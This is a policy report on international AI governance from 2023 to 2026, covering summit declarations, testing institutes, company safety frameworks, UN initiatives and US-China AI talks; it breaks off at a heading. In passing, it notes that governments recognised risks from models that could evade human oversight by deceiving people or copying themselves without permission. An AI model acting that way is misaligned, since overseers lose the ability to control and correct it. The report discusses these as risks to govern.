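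The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can find out which company supplied a car's driving software, but a finished program or a new drug may carry no trace of the model that helped design it. As AI spreads through ordinary work, a ban on everything made with its help would cover most of the economy, and a narrower ban would leave gaps.

In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack exclude systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, and expect those systems to need a different approach. The Council of Europe's convention has a similar gap.

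### Trager's proposal for 2026

On 3 December 2026, Trager argued for the idea again in *Foreign Affairs*, more urgently and with a simpler design. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Instead, he wants a summit or a meeting of ministers to set up a standards body by declaration, as the G7 did with FATF, and thinks this could take only months.

The body's standards could prohibit models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They could also require independent safety evaluations and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision, with people able to stop it. Governments would write these standards into their own rules, and the body would certify the countries that met them and name those that didn't.

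A rule that developers must be able to halt recursive self-improvement goes beyond technical standard-setting. It is close to what treaty campaigners want, though national regulators would enforce it.

Members could refuse AI products and services from companies whose supply chains run through badly regulated countries. They could also withhold what those countries need to build AI. Trager suggests that the Netherlands could hold back its chip-printing machines, Germany its optical equipment, South Korea its memory chips, and Japan and Taiwan their chipmaking materials. He seems to rely less on tracing AI inside ordinary goods than he did in 2023. This is an improvement, because advanced chip machinery has far fewer suppliers than products that contain AI.

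Trager's claim that compliance would be easy to verify is only partly right. Anyone can read American law to see whether companies must report incidents, but that doesn't show whether they do, and FATF's experience suggests that the difference matters. Trager also proposes collecting data from the firms that supply computing power and making agreements for leading developers to share information directly. These measures should help show who is running very large training projects, but they would show less about how carefully the developers tested the results.

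Many national regulators would also need new powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 15 of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas it examined. But they seldom placed binding duties on the companies that build models, and the bodies responsible for AI generally weren't the ones with enforcement powers. An international body could certify such countries quickly only if it set very low requirements.

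Carnegie Endowment (2024) had already doubted that a single global body could govern AI. It thought the problems too varied and the politics too complicated, and expected several overlapping bodies instead. This criticism applies less to Trager's proposal than to broader schemes, because the proposal concentrates on the safety of advanced AI and leaves matters such as copyright and employment to other organisations.

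### What the testing institutes have learned

A standards body would need tests that give the same results in different countries. The international network of government testing institutes, which no longer has "safety" in its name, has begun this work. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Britain became its coordinator in December 2025, according to the UK government.

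The network's early joint exercises were as much about the tests as about the models:

- In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing things, and on its command of several languages. They found that small differences in method, and in how each institute ran the model, could affect the results.
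- For the next exercise, institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. How well the safeguards held up depended on the language and the type of harm. Automated graders were also not always reliable substitutes for human ones.
- In July 2025 they turned to agents. Singapore led tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on hacking. The participants concentrated on problems of method, because the testing of agents was so new, and not on ranking the models.

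These findings matter a great deal to a regulator, even if they sound minor. Suppose a rule restricts any model that succeeds at 40% or more of a set of hacking tasks. If one country's institute measures a model at 35% and another's measures it at 45%, the model is restricted only in the second country, and its developer will prefer the first institute's method. Governments have to settle such details before they can base trade restrictions on a score.

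In April, Britain promised to use the institutes' July meeting to publish best practice on evaluating models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The network can't delay a release or require a developer to hand over a model. The Business Times' *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* mentions reports that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the British institute. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but those powers come from European law, and membership of the network doesn't extend them to anyone else.

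### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20 to agree on AI safeguards during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* calls the planned agreement the "Manchester Compact", after the city that will host the leaders' summit. It has four parts:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
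- Developers are open about what they know of the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public, particularly in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

The compact would therefore deal with both safety and security. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Al Bayan points out that the compact is still a British proposal, and that it is meant to set agreed limits on risk, not to stop AI development.

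Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when it set up small working groups to agree on principles that each country then applied at home, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). But by then banks had already failed, and the American president called the first crisis summit. This time the United States is one of the main obstacles. In September a White House official said the US would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026).

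The Miami summit will probably settle little. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting, says that a separate session on AI is unlikely and that the war in Ukraine is likely to dominate. British officials plan to promote the four ideas in private. Jonathan Black, a former British G20 negotiator, expects little more than a speech from Burnham, with detailed talks to follow in 2027.

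Some people in the British government see two stages. Governments would start with technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves, and later seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. Starting with standards could get round the American objection, since countries can share a standard without creating an international body. But it would postpone deciding who enforces the standards.

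### Who would write the standards

AI companies understand their models better than most governments do, so they would inevitably play a large part in writing the standards. In the summer of 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* describes the proposed body as industry-funded and as one of several corporate blueprints that together amount to governance without a treaty or a vote. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer an expert public agency that enforces safety testing and transparency.

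The comparison with FINRA partly supports them, because a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. The United States has no such agency for AI, and the White House accord lets each company choose its own auditor.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) identifies two common failures in certification schemes. A company can display the certificate without really changing its practices, or follow the rules faithfully without achieving the scheme's purpose. Standards written by companies are open to both failures. Developers could agree on tests they already pass, or require a risk assessment without saying what level of risk is too high.

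Certifying countries wouldn't be enough to solve this. The United States had one of the world's most respected aviation regulators when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Investigators found that the regulator had left much of the aircraft's approval to Boeing employees. An AI body could reduce the danger by giving governments the final vote on standards, keeping some test questions secret, and paying evaluators from a common fund so that developers can't choose the most lenient ones. The two-stage British plan would need these protections from the start, because companies will have less reason to accept them once they are used to supervising themselves.

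### Whether China would join

China isn't a member of the testing network, but it has joined similar bodies before, including FATF in 2007. Trager thinks China and the United States would both probably join a standards body, especially if their trading partners did. As with the Paris Call, access to foreign markets could persuade Chinese companies to take part even if their government didn't.

The threat to withhold chips is less persuasive. The United States and its partners already keep many advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, so a standards body would have less left to withhold. The body could offer to restore some of that trade in return for compliance, but the United States restricts the trade partly to stay ahead of China, and might refuse even if China met every standard.

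Mutual recognition might be easier to accept. Each side could keep its own rules as long as both sets of rules achieved the same result, an approach that Bennett School (2026) calls "functional equivalence". China might test in its own laboratories whether AI models help with biological weapons, while other countries ran comparable tests in theirs. This would suit governments that refuse to take orders from a common authority. However, someone would still have to decide whether different tests were equally strict, and the network's experience shows how hard that can be even among friendly governments.

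### Whether standards can keep up

International standards commonly take about three years to develop, while AI companies release new models every few months. Europe's standards organisations missed their original April 2025 deadline for the technical standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. Andrew Strait, who worked at the British institute until August, thinks fully developed standards for the compact would also take years, according to enikos.gr. Burnham told the committee that November 2027, when the Manchester summit takes place, would be too late to agree on safeguards.

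Some bodies can move faster. Trager points out that FATF adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks. It also helps to separate the parts of a standard that will last from those that won't. Cihon and colleagues suggest basing certification on lasting criteria for how a company governs itself, and adjusting the technical criteria as AI changes. A duty to report a serious incident within 24 hours would make sense for almost any model, while a particular hacking test might be useless within a year.

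Setting standards faster would not help where nobody yet knows what works. Aviation standards reflect decades of investigating crashes, and a regulator can require a part because engineers know how it fails. The AI Security Institute said in the letter Burnham cited that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. A standard can require developers to look for signs of danger, report them and pause when they find them, but it can't certify that a much more capable model is safe until someone discovers how to determine that.

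## What the summit declarations of 2023 to 2026 achieved

At summits at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, governments and AI companies promised to look for signs of danger in new models and share what they find. The companies also promised to stop if they couldn't make a model safe enough. Two later summits, in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026, were mainly about other topics. No government took on a legal duty at any of the four, so the best test of the promises is what governments and companies did afterwards.

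The official texts compare as follows:

| Summit | Main promises | Who signed | Who did not | Balance of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Build a shared scientific understanding of frontier risks, develop national policies, meet again | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | No government that attended | Mostly safety, including misuse and loss of control |
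| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders: connect the safety institutes. Ministers: propose thresholds for severe risk before Paris | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China (the texts give no reason) | Ministers' statement: six paragraphs on safety, four on innovation, three on inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | Widen access to AI, support AI in the public interest, study its effects on jobs and energy | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the first list, including China | The US (opposed heavy regulation) and the UK (wanted clearer governance and more on national security) | Mostly access and growth, with one short paragraph on safety |
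| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperate through voluntary platforms and principles on access, skills, science, energy and trusted AI | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency on an early list, including the US, the UK and China | None of the leading AI powers | Mostly access and growth; one of seven themes is security, and "safety" does not appear |

### How the subject changed

At Bletchley, governments talked mostly about the risks of frontier models. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to study the risks together and to develop national policies to address them, while accepting that those policies could differ.

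The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses "safe" or "safety" 15 times, but uses "security" as a separate word only in "food security". It still covers much of what governments now call AI security, because the signatories counted intentional misuse as a safety risk.

All 28 governments present signed the Bletchley Declaration, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported at the time, and New Zealand joined a year later. In a second statement, ten governments, the EU and the leading AI companies agreed to work together on testing new models, for national security as well as safety. China was not among the participants listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). So although the summit brought the United States and China together, the practical work on security went to a group of friendly states.

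The same ten governments and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Ministers from a larger group of countries then agreed on the most specific text of the series. According to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the ministers recognised severe risks from models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and from models that could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

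China did not join the ministers' statement, according to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The statement mentioned "safety and security" together four times and cited Resolution 1540, the UN rule on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. That is the subject on which rivals are supposed to find it easiest to agree. China had also accepted both misuse and loss of control as dangers six months earlier, so it may have objected more to the thresholds, or to the other signatories, than to the subject.

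The French hosts of the third summit wanted a broader meeting, and people from more than 100 countries took part. The signatories' priorities included cheaper access to AI, competitive markets, good jobs and lower energy use. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the paragraph on safety has about 70 words, roughly a tenth of the text. The signatories used it to praise the first two summits, but they mentioned neither catastrophic harm nor thresholds. According to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the statement, like those of earlier summits, concerned only civil uses of AI.

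India went further in the same direction. Its declaration has seven themes, including skills, science and energy, and the signatories mostly "take note" of voluntary schemes that others had already drawn up. The companies had made promises about dangerous models in Seoul, but in New Delhi one of their two commitments was to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* reports that the summit also attracted over $250 billion in investment commitments for AI infrastructure.

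The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists both Russia and Ukraine, and both Israel and Iran, as signatories. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later put the total at 91 countries and organisations. Governments probably sign more readily when a text commits them to less, but the hosts in Paris and New Delhi also invited many more countries than the British had.

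### Why the United States and Britain refused in Paris

The American and British refusals came on the same day, and many reports treated them as one event. The reasons were almost opposite.

In his speech, Vice President Vance objected to rules that would hold back the industry, and American companies in particular. Washington did not immediately give a formal reason for rejecting the statement, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit*, but the administration would have disliked parts of it. In it, the signatories supported a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel, and called for a global discussion of gender equality, linguistic diversity and consumer protection.

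Britain at first said only that it would sign initiatives that were in its national interest. A government spokesperson later said that the summit statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The United States, by contrast, feared too much governance.

Some observers suspected, with some evidence, that Britain was really following the United States. But the British complaint was at least accurate, since the word "security" does not appear in the Paris statement, although "secure" does. Three days after the summit closed, Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that ministers did care about the subject.

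A year later, however, both countries signed the New Delhi declaration, which would not have satisfied Britain's objection either. The signatories said only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognised the importance of security in AI systems. They promised nothing about theft, terrorism or attacks on infrastructure, and every scheme they mentioned was voluntary. Either Britain had lowered its standards by then, or national security had not been its only reason for refusing to sign the year before.

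The American signature is easier to explain, because the New Delhi declaration did not mention the UN's plans, and it referred to national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures". The United States could therefore sign it even though Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, rejected global governance of AI at the summit, as Free Malaysia Today reported in *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026).

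The United States signed again once "security" had replaced "safety" in the text, which could support the case for building agreements on security. The new word may have helped, but the text had also lost nearly everything else that Washington disliked, and nobody can tell from one signature which change mattered.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought the American signature was a bad sign because it showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns on AI safety, was a little more hopeful. He told the news agency AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that countries should build on them to reach binding commitments.

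### The institutes and their network

The government institutes that test AI models are the most visible result of the early summits. Britain and the United States set up the first ones, and Japan and Singapore had followed by the time of the Seoul meeting, according to SecurityWeek.

The Bletchley summit probably had more effect on when Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes, and perhaps on the institutes' similar names, than on whether the institutes would exist. Britain announced its institute a week before the summit, and it grew out of a government taskforce on frontier AI that had been working since the spring. The American commerce secretary announced hers at the summit, but two days earlier President Biden had ordered her department to write guidance on testing advanced models, so the United States would have needed a similar body anyway.

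The network that connects them, however, seems to be partly a product of the Seoul summit. The leaders there declared a "shared ambition" to create one, and it met for the first time six months later. Nine of its ten members had signed the leaders' declaration, and Kenya, the tenth, had signed the ministers' statement. Governments sometimes cooperate on technical work without a summit, but these ten probably wouldn't have formed a group so quickly without the declaration. The summit therefore also contributed to the joint tests that followed, which showed how far results depend on method.

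Companies were slower to keep their commitments. Four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Access improved later that year, when the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. But access still depends on the companies' goodwill, and in 2026 Anthropic was reported to have withheld a model from the British institute.

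### The International AI Safety Report

Bletchley's clearest achievement is the *International AI Safety Report*. It began as a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, which the participating governments supported, as a British minister told the UK Parliament soon after the summit. An interim version appeared just before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute to it. Around 30 governments, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel for the first edition.

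The governments in Seoul resolved to support future editions of the report, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. They have mostly done so, but *Time* reported in February 2026 that the United States had withheld its support from the second edition. That edition still came out, because the report depends more on scientists and a host government than on every country's approval.

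The Bletchley summit produced a review of AI risk that governments had asked for and whose advisers they had helped to choose, which makes its conclusions harder for them to dismiss as one campaign group's opinion. Researchers would have gone on publishing about AI risk without the summit, so the findings themselves can't be credited to it.

A UN panel of 40 scientists now does work similar to the Bletchley report. In June 2026 it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). The panel has its own mandate from the General Assembly, so governments would probably have had an official scientific assessment by mid-2026 even without the Bletchley report. The summit gave them one about two years earlier, which is a long time in this field.

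It is much harder to show that the report changed what governments did. Bengio and his colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, so a minister can praise the report without acting on it. The signatories in New Delhi met two weeks after the second edition appeared and did not mention it.

### Thresholds that never arrived

The ministers' plan in Seoul to propose risk thresholds is unusually easy to check because they named a date. A threshold is a level of risk, or a dangerous ability, at which a developer has to add safeguards or stop. Governments could have agreed, for example, that a model crosses the threshold if it gives a person with basic training substantial help in making a known pathogen. Each institute could then have designed tests for that ability, and developers would have known in advance which results would require them to add safeguards or stop.

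The date passed, and the Paris statement contains no thresholds, mentions no proposals, and gives no reason for the delay. The ministers had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals, so they didn't strictly break a promise. But developing them was the most useful thing any government had offered to do at these summits, and nobody took it up again in New Delhi.

One likely reason is that the summits have no permanent staff. Each host chooses its own subject, and after Britain and South Korea handed over to France, nobody was responsible for finishing the work their ministers had started. The Financial Action Task Force also grew out of a summit, but the G7 gave it members and a task that continued after the meeting.

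### What sixteen companies promised

In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. Zhipu made these commitments even though the Chinese government made none at the summit. More companies joined over the following months, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and by the Paris summit 20 had signed.

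Each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the time of the Paris summit. The framework would explain how the company measures severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. The companies would set these thresholds themselves. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not reduce its risks enough, a commitment that Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* highlighted.

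Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, by METR's count. Three of these can't be credited to Seoul, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs before the summit (Google DeepMind by only four days). Several of the other nine, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published in February 2025, the month of the deadline. Companies that had planned to publish anyway would probably have done so over a longer period, so the timing is good evidence that Seoul made a difference. Seoul may not have been the only cause, since European officials were drafting a code of practice for AI companies at the same time.

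Publishing a framework is easy if its quality does not matter. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues examined all twelve frameworks. They based 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on how the company identifies, analyses, reduces and oversees its risks. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company could have scored 52% by copying the best existing practice on every criterion.

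Few companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or said which model abilities would make them pause development. These gaps were close to the centre of the Seoul promises, because a promise to stop at an intolerable level of risk means little if the company hasn't said what that level is.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* covers what companies do as well as what they write. In the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies from A to F on 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received C+, Google DeepMind C, and the other five D or D−. No company scored above D for its plans to control AI as capable as people. The overall grades were slightly better than in the July 2025 edition, when OpenAI had a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Zhipu an F, though the indicators had also changed.

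Signatories can be roughly compared with non-signatories, because two of the eight companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had never signed the Seoul commitments. Those two had the lowest scores, but Meta, xAI and Zhipu had signed and did only slightly better. The three companies with the best grades were the three that had published frameworks before Seoul. A company's attitude to safety seems to matter more than whether it signed.

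Both assessments have limits. Stelling and colleagues scored documents, so a company could score well and still ignore its own rules. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict regulation, and some of its indicators go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. Still, a group friendlier to the industry would struggle to dispute that thresholds are missing, because anyone can check the frameworks.

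### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Both assessments came out before Anthropic, the company with the best grade in the index, changed its policy. Since 2023 it had promised to pause developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. On 24 February 2026 it adopted a rewritten policy without that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on publishing plans for safety work and reports on the risks of its models.

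This is hard to reconcile with the companies' Seoul commitments, which make no exception for competition. But it isn't a simple breach, because Anthropic could argue that the commitments still let it decide what level of risk is intolerable, and that it should consider the danger from a competitor's model when deciding.

As in the game between two states, a company that holds back alone puts itself at a disadvantage, unless it is far enough ahead to wait. If that reasoning is right, it counts against voluntary pledges in general, because almost no company in a close race has a significant lead. A government that wanted companies to keep a promise to pause would have to make sure that their competitors paused too.

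Nobody could do much about the change, because Britain and South Korea had not given any official or court the job of hearing complaints, and no penalty applied. Journalists and campaigners noticed it because Anthropic publishes its policies, so the transparency that the companies promised in Seoul worked, but it didn't stop Anthropic from changing its mind.

Stelling and colleagues point out that safety frameworks are now part of the EU's code of practice and a Californian law on frontier AI. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine those that don't follow it. Anthropic invented these frameworks and the Seoul summit helped them spread, so by 2025 legislators could require what a dozen companies were already doing. This is probably the best example of a summit promise becoming a legal duty, although California acted without any international agreement.

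### The UN dialogue in Geneva

Most countries had no part in any of this. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries taking part had never been in a discussion on AI before (allAfrica, 2026). His figure seems high, since dozens of countries had signed the declarations in Paris and New Delhi, but he may not have counted signing as taking part.

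UN members agreed to hold the dialogue separately from the summits, in the 2024 Global Digital Compact, after an advisory body recommended that countries govern AI together. The Paris signatories supported the plan, but it would almost certainly have gone ahead without their support.

Guterres made safety the first of four priorities in his opening speech, as published by the United Nations. He argued that if countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". One concrete result was an AI Child Safety Pledge, which Guterres announced with a call for independent testing before AI systems reach children, according to 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children's rights at first UN AI Summit*.

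A forum with nearly every country in it has advantages if the aim is fairness. It is a less promising place to settle what frontier developers must do, because most participants have no such developers and the few that do are the hardest to persuade. Governments can agree quickly on something like the pledge on children, but they would need much longer to agree on thresholds.

### The summit in Bridgetown

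Guterres tried again at the November summit in Barbados, where he restored the word "safety" to the title after the French and Indian hosts had left it out. In his speech he gave governments a year to develop a common framework and asked for independent oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. The joint call he read out at the end was only for governments to "begin discussions" on such a framework.

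The framework would combine safety measures, testing methods, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't manage these alone. It would not be a treaty. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described it as a structure on which countries could build their own arrangements. Guterres also rejected a single model for all countries. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted them to use common terms and carry out comparable assessments.

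Most of this would suit supporters of shared standards, and much of it repeats what ministers said in Seoul. Two things were new, or at least had more support. According to Xinhua, Guterres wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other's mistakes. He also gave far more attention to countries that would suffer from an AI accident without having caused it. Gill cited a World Bank report counting 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones.

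Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more concrete than most speakers. She thought an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados. She also thought her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and she would make this a condition of buying it. A small country could put that condition in its own contracts without waiting for anyone else, though a large AI company might give up the sale rather than accept it.

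The organisers never planned to negotiate a text, and they left out military uses. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the final declaration as a political appeal from the hosts without firm promises of money. Guterres wants about $3 billion in initial pledges for a fund to help countries build AI skills, but the declaration lists no donors. The newspaper also found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and several Chinese experts to attend.

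Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for the framework. As of early December, the framework is a proposal with a deadline but no agreed process for meeting it.

### Did the declarations replace action?

Kak's criticism of the New Delhi summit suggests a more serious charge against all these meetings. Governments may have signed declarations to avoid passing laws, and companies may have made promises to keep regulators away.

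To prove that the summits delayed regulation, a critic would need a case in which a government was ready to act and held back because of one. Good examples are hard to find. The EU completed its AI Act in 2024, between the Bletchley and Paris summits, and California passed its law in 2025. The Trump administration did give up on regulation, but it hardly needed a declaration as an excuse, and it refused to sign the one in Paris. Domestic politics usually explains the absence of laws better than summits do.

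A milder version of the charge is more convincing. Summits take up the time of ministers and officials, and they let a leader appear to deal with a problem by repeating that it is important. In 2024 governments had a specific task and a deadline, but by 2026 they were taking note of voluntary playbooks. They were promising less even though frontier models had become far more capable and the danger described at Bletchley had become easier to see.

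Russell's more hopeful view fits the first two summits. Without them there would probably be no testing network, the scientific report would have come later or not at all, and perhaps nine companies would have had no published framework in 2025. The two later summits achieved little comparable on dangerous models. The French and Indian governments might reply that they had other aims, and that cheaper access to AI matters more to most of the countries that attended.

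In each of the successes, somebody had a definite job. Bengio had a report to write, the institutes had tests to run, and companies had a document to publish by a certain month. The thresholds had a deadline, but no person or body was responsible for them. None of the successes needed China's agreement, and only the network relied on continued American cooperation. The successes also didn't depend on whether the text said "safety" or "security", since the British institute and the network both kept working after they changed their names.

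### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates is due to follow in 2028. A demand that the Geneva meeting produce verifiable results has come from the Swiss parliament, which can put pressure on the Swiss government but not on its guests.

Much of what governments have signed so far would fail that test. Nobody can check whether a government has deepened its understanding of security. The Swiss could ask for smaller promises that an outsider can check, for example that each country will name an office by the end of 2027 to receive incident reports, or that its developers will publish the abilities at which they would stop training. They could also ask the testing network to report at the 2028 summit on who had kept these promises, which would give the summits the follow-up they have lacked.

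The Geneva summit comes five months before the G20 summit in Manchester and before Guterres's one-year deadline, so governments could use it to prepare texts for both. But they could also end up with three overlapping sets of promises and no clear idea which one counts.

The harder problem is which countries will sign. The United States signed in New Delhi, where the declaration contained nothing to verify. If Switzerland insists on results that others can verify, it may get a useful agreement among fewer countries, and it will have to decide whether to accept another agreement without the United States.

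## Whether shared threats bring the United States and China together

Most of the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement that neither government joins can do little about the most capable models. If a shared danger can bring rivals together, it should do so for these two governments. Their leaders have discussed AI several times since 2024, and the talks continued after a change of American president. By early December 2026 the two governments had produced a joint sentence about nuclear weapons, a plan for a warning channel, and an understanding about military AI that only the United States had described publicly.

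### From Geneva to Beijing

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

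The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw them largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing AI risks. Afterwards the White House said it had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions. The officials issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

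The presidents made more progress six months later. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the commitment. It was the first statement of its kind by the two countries. It required no policy change from the United States, which had adopted the same policy for itself in 2022. It also covered only the decision itself, so a president who ordered a launch because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles would still have complied with it.

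Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said on 19 May that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). This confirmed an earlier statement by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance*. Guo spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but named no particular risk.

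### The September agreement

In early September, *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) reported that the two governments were preparing their first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump's return. But when Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described consultations on economic and trade issues and mentioned AI only in a single sentence at the end.

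The delegations now matched, since each government had sent its chief economic negotiator. But this also made the people who negotiate over tariffs and chips responsible for AI safety, which makes it easier for either side to trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another.

Xi then spent three days in Washington. Both governments announced on 26 September that they would set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). CBS saw no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

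The two governments described the AI agreement in nearly the same words. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and the Chinese wording comes from The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
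| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Warnings | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", yet the Chinese ministry continued to call it AI. The difference in wording matters little in practice, but it is a small reason for caution about relying on one side's account of what both accepted.

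More usefully, both governments wrote "incidents", so a victim could use the channel before knowing whether it had suffered an accident or an attack.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

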